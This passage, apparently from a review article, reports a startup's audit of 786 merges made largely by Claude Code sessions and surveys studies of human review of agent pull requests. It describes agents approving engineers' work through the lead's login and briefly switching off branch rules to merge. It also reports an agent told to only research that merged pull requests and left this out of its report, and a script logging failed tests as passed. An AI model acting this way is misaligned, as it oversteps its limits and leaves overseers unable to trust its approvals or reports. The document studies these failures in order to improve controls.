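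Anthropic has since started giving the filter the repository's current state before a command that could discard uncommitted work. This might prevent some losses like those yurukusa collected. It's unclear whether this would have helped in the Karakun case, where Claude committed the deletions and then pushed them. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

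## An audit of 786 merges at one company

Most of the evidence so far comes from incidents that people chose to report or from tasks invented for tests. Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup, instead examined every pull request merged in the company's product repository from its creation on 21 July 2026 to 16 October. The audit covered all 786 merges, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

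Bashi AI is building software that extracts figures from a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for analysts at credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accounting firm issues a report on whether a company's security controls are well designed (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time.

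The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for these audits. The criteria don't require a specific set of controls, as AICPA (2022) pointed out in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so each company has to choose its own. Under CC8.1, the criterion for software changes, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way.

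Bashi AI chose to meet it with a branch rule. Changes could enter main, and releases the production branch, only through a pull request. An account other than the author's had to approve the pull request, and a required check named "test" had to pass. Any push to production deploys automatically. The team deliberately exempted merges between working branches.

### Three people and many agent sessions

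The engineering team has three people. Manji set the priorities and ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, while two engineers reviewed pull requests and also wrote code with their own agents. One of Manji's sessions, the orchestrator, tracked the work and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Other sessions each handled one feature or data task, and any session could start further agents for a single step.

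None of these agents had its own GitHub identity. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch rules. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts.

GitHub's records alone therefore can't show which actions came from agents. Manji searched the saved transcripts of about 2,240 sessions for every command that approved or merged a pull request, and matched each one to the GitHub event that followed. A hand check of 30 randomly chosen matches found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the saved transcripts went back only to 14 September.

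Manji attributes 657 of the 786 pull requests, or 84%, at least partly to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit mark, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from Manji's account without a mark, and he counted them because sessions opened nearly all of that account's pull requests. The transcripts confirmed this for 330 of the 342 that they covered. A search for marks alone would have found about a third of the agents' pull requests.

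### When a merge counts as approved and tested

For each merge, Manji asked whether the approval and the check both applied to the exact code that went in, and whether both came first. Let *h* be the pull request's head commit when it merged, and *t* the time of the merge. The merge meets the standard if both of these conditions hold:

- Before *t*, an account other than the author's approved *h*. This must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and it must not have been dismissed.
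- Of all the runs of "test" on *h* that started before *t*, the one that started last succeeded, and it finished before *t*.

Here *h* is the last commit on the pull request's branch, not the squashed commit that GitHub creates on main. Using the last run prevents an old pass from hiding a newer failure. If "test" passed at 10:00 and failed on a second run at 10:05, a merge at 10:10 would not meet the standard.

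Two merges from 14 October show how this works. Both belonged to the same stack, or chain of pull requests.

Pull request 1337, at the bottom of the stack, passes. An engineer approved its head commit at 17:51:59 UTC. The check on that commit ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, and the pull request merged into main 14 seconds later. (The check was this short because, by then, "test" started only after several longer jobs had finished.)

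Pull request 1344, mentioned above, fails both conditions. An engineer had approved it, but the approval was for a commit that was no longer the head when the pull request merged at 17:16:56. The check on the new head started at 17:27:29, more than ten minutes after the merge, and eventually passed.

Calculating both conditions again is useful, even though GitHub should enforce them itself on a protected branch, because the calculation works whether or not the branch rule was on. It can find merges that happened while the rule was off, merges into unprotected branches and merges where a tool misreported a check. Checking all 786 pull requests took only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could repeat the exercise regularly.

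A list of pull requests would miss any change pushed straight to main, so Manji also compared the list with main's history. That history contained seven direct commits, all from the first two days, when the team was setting up the repository.

The standard doesn't specify what the check contains. On 8 October, for instance, the team added a test of row-level security, which limits the database rows each user can read. This test runs only after a merge, so a pass on the "test" check doesn't cover it, though it may be one of the more important tests for a company that holds clients' confidential documents.

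### Before and after the rule applied to everyone

Manji divides the twelve weeks into three periods. During setup, administrators could merge without an approval. During the five-day transition, the approval rule was on, but the team suspended it for individual merges. From 3 October the rule stayed on. The table leaves out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates software packages.

| Period and destination | Merges | Head commit approved first | Check passed first | Both |
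|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 (40%) |

In the setup period, 97% of merges had passed the tests, but many lacked a current approval. On 264 merges, no account other than the author's had approved anything beforehand, and on another 22 the approval was for an earlier commit. The team had not yet adopted the rule, so these merges did not break it.

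The rise to 100% is weak evidence of how agents behave, because GitHub was refusing every merge into main that lacked an approval or a passed check. It does confirm that these rules work as documented on a working repository, where agents held an administrator's login and merged about 20 changes a day.

Counting the bot's pull requests, the team merged about 129 a week after 28 September, up from 45. The median time from opening to merge also rose, from one hour to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute this increase to the rule, because the team also began merging pull requests one at a time, reorganised its tests and cleared a backlog in the same weeks.

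### Seventy-one approvals that an agent submitted

Of the 263 merges into main after 3 October, 71 (27%) had no valid approval except one from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals.

Suppose an engineer's agent writes a change and opens a pull request through the engineer's account. Manji's project-management session reads the change, confirms that the tests passed on the head commit and approves the pull request through Manji's login. GitHub records that the technical lead approved the engineer's work, and the pull request can merge.

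On 57 of the 71 merges, the engineer's side also carried an agent's mark. One agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub recorded two people checking each other. The other 14 had no mark on the engineer's side, but that doesn't prove a person wrote the code.

Most of the approval commands from Manji's sessions ran a script that approved only if every check on the head commit had passed, so the approvals weren't necessarily careless. But the script added little to the branch rule, which already required the main check. Beyond that, an approval's value depended on the session's own review and on whatever Manji had done.

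The study can establish who submitted each approval, but not who decided to give it. Manji sometimes decided to accept a change and had a session submit the approval. At other times Manji left the decision to a session that had been told to look for faults. GitHub stored the same record in both cases, and Manji kept no note of which was which. Any number of these 71 changes, from none to all, could therefore have gone into main without a person deciding on them.

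The transcripts show which session sent the approval and usually which session or script ran the merge. They also contain the session's review of the code. They don't show whether Manji read the change or who told the session to merge it.

The 27% is not a reliable estimate for other companies, because it depends heavily on who opened the pull requests. Manji's account opened 185 of the 263, and GitHub would not accept that account's approval on them, so an engineer's account had to approve. The engineers' accounts opened the other 78, and Manji's account supplied the only valid approval on 71 of those (91%). If the engineers had opened more of the pull requests and Manji had delegated in the same way, the overall share would have been higher.

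The borrowed account meant that Manji's agents needed approval from someone else's account, but it also let them give engineers the approval they needed. GitHub's restriction on approvals by the person who requested the work would not have helped, because it covers only GitHub's own agent.

### What the two engineers said about their reviews

The engineers' approvals on 192 merges do not prove that a human reviewed the changes either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so on 18 October he asked both engineers, whom the paper calls E1 and E2, five questions.

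E1 gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line, explaining, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." E2 gave it 4. Agents read the changes for E1, ran the tests and drafted the review. E1 then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Manji cannot establish that his own account's approvals involved this much checking, but a person who checks an agent's findings may still overlook what the agent missed.

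According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* (2026), the Anthropic team that built the company's new version-control system has similarly moved from reading each change line by line to reviewing the intention behind it.

Neither engineer was sure whether a colleague or an agent had prepared the pull requests they reviewed. E1 gave a score of 2 and E2 a score of 3 when asked whether they knew. E1 said that who prepared the code made no difference to the review.

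E1 and E2 both found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside it. E1 ran one agent-built change five times on a local machine, and a test that had passed in the automated check failed three times. The team fixed the problem before merging. E2 mentioned trying boundary values, the extreme inputs at which a program is most likely to go wrong. E2 thought reading the changes on their own added little, and E1 thought the same of approving an unchanged pull request a second time.

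E1 also described a weakness in how the team used approvals. On 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", that somebody first fix a figure which would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the pull requests before anyone had made the fix. A request for changes would have blocked the merges. E1 later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of the two.

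Two answers can't support any general claim about reviewers, and the engineers may have softened their criticism because Manji manages them both. Still, E1 had little reason to falsely admit to not reading every line. Close reading also seems to have been difficult, because after 28 September the engineers' accounts gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything, and both engineers were writing code as well.

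### Rules switched off for a few seconds at a time

Agents were able to change the branch rules themselves because Manji's login had administrator rights. On 25 September, during the setup period, one session extended the rule to administrators at 12:59 UTC. Another lifted it at 14:03, merged nine pull requests with the help of its own subagents and restored it at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests that merged that day had an approval.

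Later suspensions were shorter. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the original number ten seconds later. From 30 September, during urgent security repairs, the team's merge script lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it right after.

During the transition, 17 merges into main or production lacked the required evidence. Thirteen received an approval afterwards and four never did. Manji calls these deliberate exceptions, and the team had recorded an emergency change for all but the one on 29 September, so the agents may well have been doing what somebody wanted. But the login that let a session approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring approval, and no second person had to agree.

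Such suspensions are hard to detect afterwards. An administrator who opened GitHub's settings a minute later would have found the rule back in force. Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include programmatic access to the audit log, so Manji reconstructed the history from session transcripts and the company's change log. Agents made every rule change in the transcripts, but the transcripts wouldn't show changes that someone made on GitHub's website.

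### Four failed tests that a script reported as passed

On 1 October, while the rule was off for the security repairs, only the merge script was still checking the tests. After a person or program reran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of "test" on the head commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, and the change log recorded all four as passing.

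Three of them had failed "test", and the fourth had no run that started before it merged. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. Manji reports no resulting damage.

The script's error did no harm while GitHub enforced the check independently. It mattered only because somebody had suspended the rule, which is when a team would most need its scripts to be right.

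The team then changed the script to read the named check on the head commit, and added a written rule that no agent may record a merge as having passed without reading that check.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The stack on 14 October contained eight pull requests that restyled the product's web pages. Only the lowest, number 1337, targeted main. One engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 and left a written review of 459 to 870 characters on each. E1 says that agents draft reviews of this kind, so their length is weak evidence of how closely a person read the code.

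The orchestrator session planned to merge each pull request in the stack into the one below it, starting from the top, and then to merge the combined change into main after a final review. It did the first step with one command, which merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds.

Each of these merges gave the pull request below a new head commit. That pull request's approval now applied to an older commit, and the check had not yet run on the new one. This happened to six of the seven pull requests. The topmost one met Manji's standard because nothing had merged into it. The checks on the other six started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

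The branch rules covered only main and production, so GitHub did not block the merges. The agent broke no rule, and folding a stack before a final review is a reasonable way to work. If the team had protected the working branches like main, GitHub would have blocked each remaining merge until somebody approved the new head and the check passed. The engineer would have had to approve six intermediate versions of a change that was due for a final review anyway.

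The combined change came to 1,325 lines in 56 files. When it reached pull request 1337, GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval because the head had changed. The engineer approved the new version 34 minutes after the folding ended, and the check then passed before the merge into main. The rule worked where it applied, but GitHub's history shows the technical lead merging seven pull requests, six of them on outdated approvals, which a later reader could easily mistake for a breach. The history also doesn't show whether the engineer reviewed the combined change as carefully as the eight separate reviews had implied.

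### What GitHub did refuse

Manji found no case where GitHub accepted a merge into a protected branch in violation of an active rule. The clearest sign of enforcement is that GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests after 28 September. On 83 of those pull requests, an account approved the final head commit before the merge. The exception was a production release that was merged during the security repairs and approved five hours later.

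Only 26 of the 106 dismissals followed new commits on top of the approved version. In 51 cases, a person or an agent had rewritten the branch's history, so it no longer contained the approved commit. The remaining 29 followed a routine update with the latest version of main. GitHub said in 2023 that approvals would survive most merge base changes that brought in nothing new, but it evidently dismissed those 29 approvals anyway.

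The number doesn't measure how many unread changes the rule kept out. Some of the 26 new commits may have mattered, but E1 described reapproving an unchanged pull request as "close to zero effort". When an agent session gave the second approval, a person may not have been involved.

### Forty-five corrections, three with a mechanism

Bashi AI's agents also had written instructions, which they did not always follow. One agent was told to research a question, report back and take no action, but on 19 August it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent did not mention these actions in its report, and the team found out about them from a routine query.

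After mistakes like this one, the team wrote a standing rule in a file for later sessions to read. It wrote 45 of these rules between 21 September and 8 October. Three had a mechanism that fully enforced them, such as a setting or a script. Seven had a partial mechanism, and the other 35 were only text.

These figures show how one team responded in practice when it knew that its agents sometimes ignored instructions and was preparing for an audit. Writing a sentence is quicker than building and maintaining a mechanism. Manji didn't measure how often agents broke the 35 rules. A language model helped to assign the categories, and no second person checked them.

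Even the branch rule would only partly have prevented the August incident. Since 3 October, the rule has stopped agents from merging unapproved pull requests into main, but an agent told not to merge anything can still merge an approved pull request.

### What an auditor would probably conclude

No auditor has examined Bashi AI's records yet. Manji expects an auditor to test changes that reached production. That would include 43 of the 71 merges by mid-October but leave out the intermediate merges in the stack. An auditor would probably read the 43 approvals as decisions by the technical lead.

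According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report includes the company's description of its system, a written statement from management that the controls operated effectively throughout the period, and the auditor's opinion, with the tests and their results. Whether the merges comply would therefore depend on how Bashi AI describes its control. All 263 comply if it promises approval from a second account, but nobody can show that the 71 do if it promises approval from a second person.

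The audit's findings also depend on when the audit period starts. A period starting on 28 September would include the 17 merges that lacked evidence, whereas one starting on 3 October would include no such merges into main or production. For the earlier period, the company could point to its emergency procedure. The AICPA's criteria include a process for authorising, testing and approving urgent changes. Manji expects an auditor to judge an approval given afterwards under such a procedure less severely than no approval.

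### How far the figures can be trusted

Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper. Claude, the model studied, helped with the analysis and drafting. These are good reasons for caution, but the main finding is embarrassing to Manji, and most of the counts come from GitHub's records. Manji suggests that one of the engineers rerun the calculation. Outsiders can't, because the company won't release its transcripts or source code, although Manji has promised to publish the scripts.

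The explanations are less certain than the counts. They rest partly on a change log that agents helped write, and that log recorded four failed tests as passed. Full enforcement also lasted only two weeks, so it can't show whether the team would keep the rule on during its next emergency.

The study also measures evidence of approval, not the quality of the code. It doesn't compare faults in the 71 merges with faults in the other 192, so an agent's review might have caught as many faults as a busy engineer's, or far fewer. It describes how one team's controls worked more completely than any of the incident reports, because it includes the merges in which nothing went wrong. But it covers only one repository and three people, so it can't establish a rate for other teams.

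### The remedies, and which of them the team had tried

By 19 October, three days after the study ended, the team had fully adopted one item on Manji's checklist and tried two others once.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities, approval by code owners who are people, and branch settings that only people can change | Agents approving through a person's login or suspending the rule | Planned, untested |
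| Approval of the latest push by an account other than the one that made it | Late changes that nobody else has approved | Planned, untested |
| A session identifier in every review and merge message | Not knowing which session acted | Planned, untested |
| A decision on which branches need evidence, with rules to match | Outdated approvals in stacks | Planned, untested |
| Merge tools that read the named check on the head commit | Failed tests reported as passed | In use |
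| A regular run of Manji's calculation, reported by branch | Merges that escaped the rule | Run once, for the study |
| A log of every change to the branch rules, with its author and reason | Brief suspensions | Untested |
| Regular questions to reviewers about what they read | Approvals that reveal nothing about the review | Asked once, for the study |

Giving agents separate identities matters most for the 71 approvals, but the code-owner rule would also be needed so that approvals from the agents' own accounts don't count. Manji cites another project that found the same problem and moved its agent to a separate GitHub app in October.

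A session identifier helps trace an action, but an agent can write anything in a review. Manji applies the same reasoning to records of who made a decision. Such a record is independent evidence only if it reaches the repository through a channel that no agent can use, such as an account that only the decision-maker can log in to.

It is unclear whether the latest-push rule would have blocked any of the 71 merges. On some of them, Manji's account made the last push, which was an update from main, and then approved the pull request. The rule would reject that approval only if GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs review, and the team has not tested this.

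Which branches to cover depends on where a company wants to collect its evidence. Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day in September. @IT reports that the company concentrates on automated tests between merge and deployment, because a merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work at that scale. Many of Anthropic's merges might fail Manji's standard even if no untested code reached a customer. A company that works this way would have to collect its evidence at deployment instead.

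At Bashi AI, agents were still using Manji's login on 19 October, and the working branches were still unprotected. The team had prepared its tests for GitHub's merge queue but not switched the queue on. Manji plans to apply the first four remedies before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description that the auditor receives.

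## Who reviews agents' pull requests in public repositories

Manji had transcripts of his agents' work in only one private repository. Researchers who study public repositories can count hundreds of thousands of pull requests, but they have no transcripts, so they have to infer from GitHub's public records which pull requests came from agents and who looked at them. Most of these researchers start from a dataset called AIDev.

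### How researchers find an agent's pull request

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, describes one GitHub search for each agent. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, the search matches branch names that begin with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. For Devin, a hosted coding agent, it matches the bot account that opens the pull requests. For Claude Code, it matches the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which Claude Code adds to its work.

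By August 2025 these searches had returned 932,791 pull requests. According to *Will It Survive?* (2026), 814,522 of them came from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Most studies of review use a subset of AIDev containing 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, each with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users who like a project). Codex accounts for about 65% of these pull requests and Claude Code for 1.4%.

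Claude Code's share is probably too low. *AgenTag* (2026) explains that Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so AIDev can find its pull requests only by the added line. Without that line, the pull request looks like the developer's own. Most of the agents' pull requests at Bashi AI lacked such a mark, and Manji called the engineers' pull requests without one "unmarked" instead of human-written. AIDev could also mistake a developer's pull request for an agent's. *Will It Survive?* cautions that AIDev's signals don't prove that the agent wrote the code. For example, a developer could push their own commits to a `codex/` branch.

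The account that opens a pull request also affects what looks like review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. If a developer asks for a correction in a comment on a Codex pull request and then merges it, GitHub's record shows an author commenting on and merging their own work. The same actions on a Devin pull request appear as a comment and a merge by someone other than the author.

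### Pull requests with no recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews on all 33,596 pull requests and found that 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review from either people or AI tools. Other researchers have cited this result as a lack of human review, but that share is larger because another 7,625 pull requests had reviews only from AI tools. In total, 84% showed no sign of human review and 16% did.

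Someone may have read some of the pull requests in the 84% counted as unreviewed. Duma and colleagues count any pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish silent approval from no review. They also warn that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a record.

Not all of the comments people left were evaluations. Of 11,118 human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% dealt with other automation. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

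These figures look less damning when compared with reviews of people's own pull requests. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by humans in the same repositories. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Among pull requests that received a review, however, people reviewed only 8% of the agents' without any AI tool, compared with 25% of the humans'.

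So the repository seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote the code. Excluding the shared repositories leaves 23,980 pull requests by agents, and a person helped review only about 10% of them. Many may come from projects that rarely review people's changes either, but the comparison includes no human pull requests from those projects.

### One developer for most pull requests

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied how many people handled each of 25,264 merged or closed pull requests. Copilot, Codex and Claude Code opened these in 2,361 repositories between May and July 2025. Raida and Hou report that a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it in 78.9% of the pull requests, although their count of 19,488 is 77.1% of the sample. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and committed nothing.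 Two or more people took part in 11.3%.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found a formal review on 24.2% of AIDev's 33,596 pull requests, or about 8,100. Raida and Hou drew their 19,488 cases from the same set, so at least 11,000 of them can't have had a formal review. In those cases, the "reviewer" was somebody who had commented, or perhaps had only merged or closed the pull request. These records don't fully support the typical case described in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, in which a developer reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing and merges it.

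Who counts as a "committer" is also doubtful. Raida and Hou count a commit as human unless it contains an agent's name or another sign of automation, so if Codex commits under the developer's name, the developer counts as having changed the code. The 78.9% could therefore include someone who started Codex and later clicked the merge button without reading anything.

The study is better evidence that a second person rarely takes part in handling an agent's pull request. This is unavoidable in a project with one maintainer, but even in projects with 16 or more contributors, one person most often handled the pull request alone. Raida told Help Net Security that even small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests mostly used a single reviewer. Pull requests handled by one person were merged about as often (81.2%) as those handled by several (80.3%).

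### Who started the work and who merged it

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) sorts 29,585 merged or closed pull requests from AIDev by who started them and who approved them. It treats whoever made the first commit as having started the pull request, and the account that merged it as the approver. This "approver" may not have submitted an approval, and may be the pull request's own author.

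Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Cursor. For Codex and Claude Code, humans started at least 95.6%. Chung and Hassan conclude that the first three act as collaborators that take the initiative, and the other two as assistants that people direct. But AIDev had labelled all of these pull requests as agents' work. The division closely follows whose name appears on the commits, so it may reflect how agents are identified more than who takes the initiative. Cursor, for instance, opens pull requests through the developer's account but usually commits under its own name.

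Human accounts merged nearly all the pull requests that were merged. Automated accounts merged 54, or 0.24%, and a person had reviewed 33 of these first. Chung and Hassan treat the other 21, 0.07% of the whole sample, as the most that agents could have merged on their own authority. That upper limit holds only if agents never merge through a person's login. Agents at Bashi AI routinely did, and this method would have counted their merges as human.

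The study also found large differences between agents in how often their pull requests entered a review phase before closing. 90.3% of Copilot's did, while 76.5% of Codex's merged without entering one. A request for review was enough to start the phase, even if nobody responded. Chung and Hassan excluded 42% of Copilot's pull requests because the data didn't include their outcome. Most of these had reached a limit of 30 recorded events, so the study probably lost many of the longest discussions.

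Chung and Hassan suggest that the local rules and habits of the projects using each agent explain part of the apparent difference between agents. In 34 repositories that used agents from both groups, humans carried out a larger share of merges for the "assistants" than for the "collaborators", the reverse of the pattern across all repositories.

### Approval and the author's merge button

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests that agents and humans submitted to the same maintainers. It covers pull requests opened between January and June 2025 in the airbyte, cal.com, crewAI, liam and onlook repositories. The researchers removed bots and AI-written work from the human group, which left 953 pull requests by humans to compare with 1,059 by agents, almost all by Devin. In the table, a "third party" is any account other than the author's.

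| Outcome | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Review or comment from a third party | 89% | 95% |
| Approval from a third party | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those with approval | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those without approval | 12% | 61% |
| Merged, overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Pull requests that a third party had approved almost always merged, whether an agent or a human wrote them. Most of the overall gap between human and agent merge rates comes from pull requests that nobody approved. Humans' unapproved pull requests merged five times as often as agents', and in 88% of those cases the author did the merge. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, agents' pull requests merged slightly more often than humans', though the difference could be due to chance.

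In airbyte, third parties approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but 152 of the 162 were merged. They approved a much higher share of agent pull requests, 72 of 169, but only 8 of the 97 they didn't approve were merged. Devin therefore seems to have faced a stricter standard than human contributors because it had a separate account, so its pull requests were usually merged only if another person acted.

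In crewAI, the gap was in approvals instead. Third parties approved 205 of 284 human pull requests and 31 of 283 from agents. In one case, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to the pull request description, duplicated results sent to the language model. A maintainer's account posted an AI-written review two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

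The difference can't be due to the agent's code, because both changes deleted the same lines. The maintainers may have distrusted the bot or not noticed its pull request. The sample is too small to give a general rate, since it covers five repositories and mostly one agent, but Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 358 performance fixes from a wider set of projects. Third parties approved 24% of the agents' fixes and 41% of the humans'. In both groups, at least 94% of the approved fixes were merged.

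### Why the studies disagree about how much review there is

Duma and colleagues found a recorded review on 39% of agents' pull requests, while Qi and colleagues found a third-party review or comment on 89%. The studies differ mainly in their samples. Duma and colleagues covered 2,807 repositories, many with little recorded review, and most of the pull requests came from Codex. Their figure rises to 71% in the repositories that also have human pull requests in the dataset. Qi and colleagues chose five busy repositories and mostly studied pull requests from Devin.

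Both studies include reviews by AI tools, which inflate both figures but don't alone explain the gap. In crewAI, the maintainer's account posted a comment crediting "a crew of AI Agents" on 220 of the 283 pull requests by agents. No other third party commented on 162 of those 220. Without those 162, the 89% would fall to about 74%.

Devin's separate account also raises the figure, because a comment from the person who requested the work counts as a third party's. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a performance fix in cal.com, the requester is listed as "keith@cal.com". Three minutes after Devin opened the pull request, a maintainer called keithwillcode, apparently the same person, suggested a stricter test, and later merged the change. Another maintainer also approved the fix, but the requester's comment alone would have put it in the 89%.

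In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) classed 9,799 of 11,048 closed pull requests (89%) as "human-reviewed" after removing those that only bots had reviewed. This 89% measures something different from the earlier one. It is so high that the filter probably kept pull requests with no review at all. The researchers inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% had neither feedback that led to revisions nor commits by a reviewer. For Codex, this was true of 165 out of 167.

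Using a narrower measure, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found a lower rate, with review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents (22%).

| Source | Agents' pull requests | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 in 2,807 repositories | Any recorded review, including by AI | 39% |
| Duma and colleagues | The same | A review in which a person took part | 16% |
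| *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* | The same | Review or comment from an account other than the author's | 40% |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 in repositories that also have human ones | Any recorded review, including by AI | 71% |
| *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* | 6,819 accepted | Review comments | 22% |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,059 in five repositories | Review or comment from an account other than the author's | 89% |
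| Qi and colleagues | The same | Approval from an account other than the author's | 35% |

For a team that relies on required approval, the 35% is the most relevant of these figures, because a comment doesn't satisfy that rule.

### Agents behind human accounts

AIDev mostly covers pull requests whose author, branch name or description identifies an agent. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) also searched individual commits for signs of agents. They studied 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that tools such as Terraform use to set up servers, networks and access rights.

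In this study, an agent is disclosed if it opened the pull request from its own account or if the pull request carries its signature. It is silent if a developer or an ordinary bot opened the pull request but at least one commit contains a trace of an agent, such as a co-author line or an agent's email address. Silent agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. From June 2025, the number of disclosed pull requests stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month, while the number of silent ones kept growing. A study limited to disclosed agents would therefore have missed most of the growth.

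| Group | Pull requests | Merge rate | Difference from humans overall | Difference within the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (no agent trace found) | 199,343 | 78.9% | – | – |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |

Silent agents' pull requests merged more often than humans' overall because silent agents mostly worked in repositories that merge nearly everything. In repositories with silent agents, 86.2% of human pull requests merged, against 75.6% elsewhere. Within the same repository, silent agents' pull requests merged less often than humans'. The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month.

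Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even if they do worse in every repository. In an invented example, one repository merges 90% of human pull requests and another merges 60%. If people submit 1,000 to each, 1,500 of the 2,000 merge, or 75%. Agents' merge rates are 4 points lower in both repositories, at 86% and 56%, but they submit 900 pull requests to the first and only 100 to the second. Their overall rate is therefore 83% (774 plus 56 merges out of 1,000), which is 8 points higher than the rate for people.

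The comparison within repositories better shows how maintainers treat the two groups. It can't show that agents' work is worse, because developers who use agents may differ from their colleagues in experience or in whether they are allowed to merge.

Copilot's pull requests merged 86.6% of the time when a developer pushed the agent's commits, and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. The developers may have discarded weaker work before pushing, and many could probably merge their own pull requests. For Claude, disclosure made little difference, with merge rates of 88% to 90% in both forms, and Claude Code normally uses the developer's account either way. This fits the pattern Qi and colleagues found, in which the account that opens the pull request matters more than whether an agent was involved.

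Barrak and colleagues' "human" group still includes any agents that left no trace in their commits, which would tend to make the groups look more alike. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) compares agent-written pull requests with other pull requests. Many of the agent-written ones were opened by developers who often work in the same repository, so the study does not compare agents with people working alone.

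### Rules and refusals that leave no public record

AIDev contains no branch-protection settings. Chung and Hassan point out that GitHub's API shows a repository's protection rules only to its administrators. Anyone who can read the repository can see its active rulesets, but these may differ from the ones that applied to a merge in June 2025.

In Qi and colleagues' five repositories, about 270 human pull requests merged with no third-party approval, so no approval requirement was in effect for those merges. Either the branch had no such rule, or somebody had suspended or bypassed it. Approved merges reveal much less about the rules, because some teams approve changes out of habit even where no rule requires it.

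The records can't show whether a reviewer read the code. In Chung and Hassan's data, a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review appear as the same event. The reasons for rejection are often missing too. Peralta and colleagues found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections they inspected. In the infrastructure study, the share was 54% for silent agents and 75% for disclosed ones.

When a server rejects an agent's push to main, the commits never reach the shared repository, so researchers have nothing to collect. If a rule blocks a merge, the pull request stays open and looks like any other that is waiting for a reviewer. So only GitHub or the repositories' owners could count how often branch rules stopped an agent.

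## What reviewers catch, and whether an AI's approval should count

Even a GitHub approval of the head commit doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed a fault in it. An experiment can measure this because the researchers know where the faults are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work and counted how many the 36 participants dealt with.

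### Faults that passed the automated checks

Each participant did six short Python programming tasks. For each one, they read the requirements and asked the agent to write a function. They could then edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automated checks before they could submit it, and the researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

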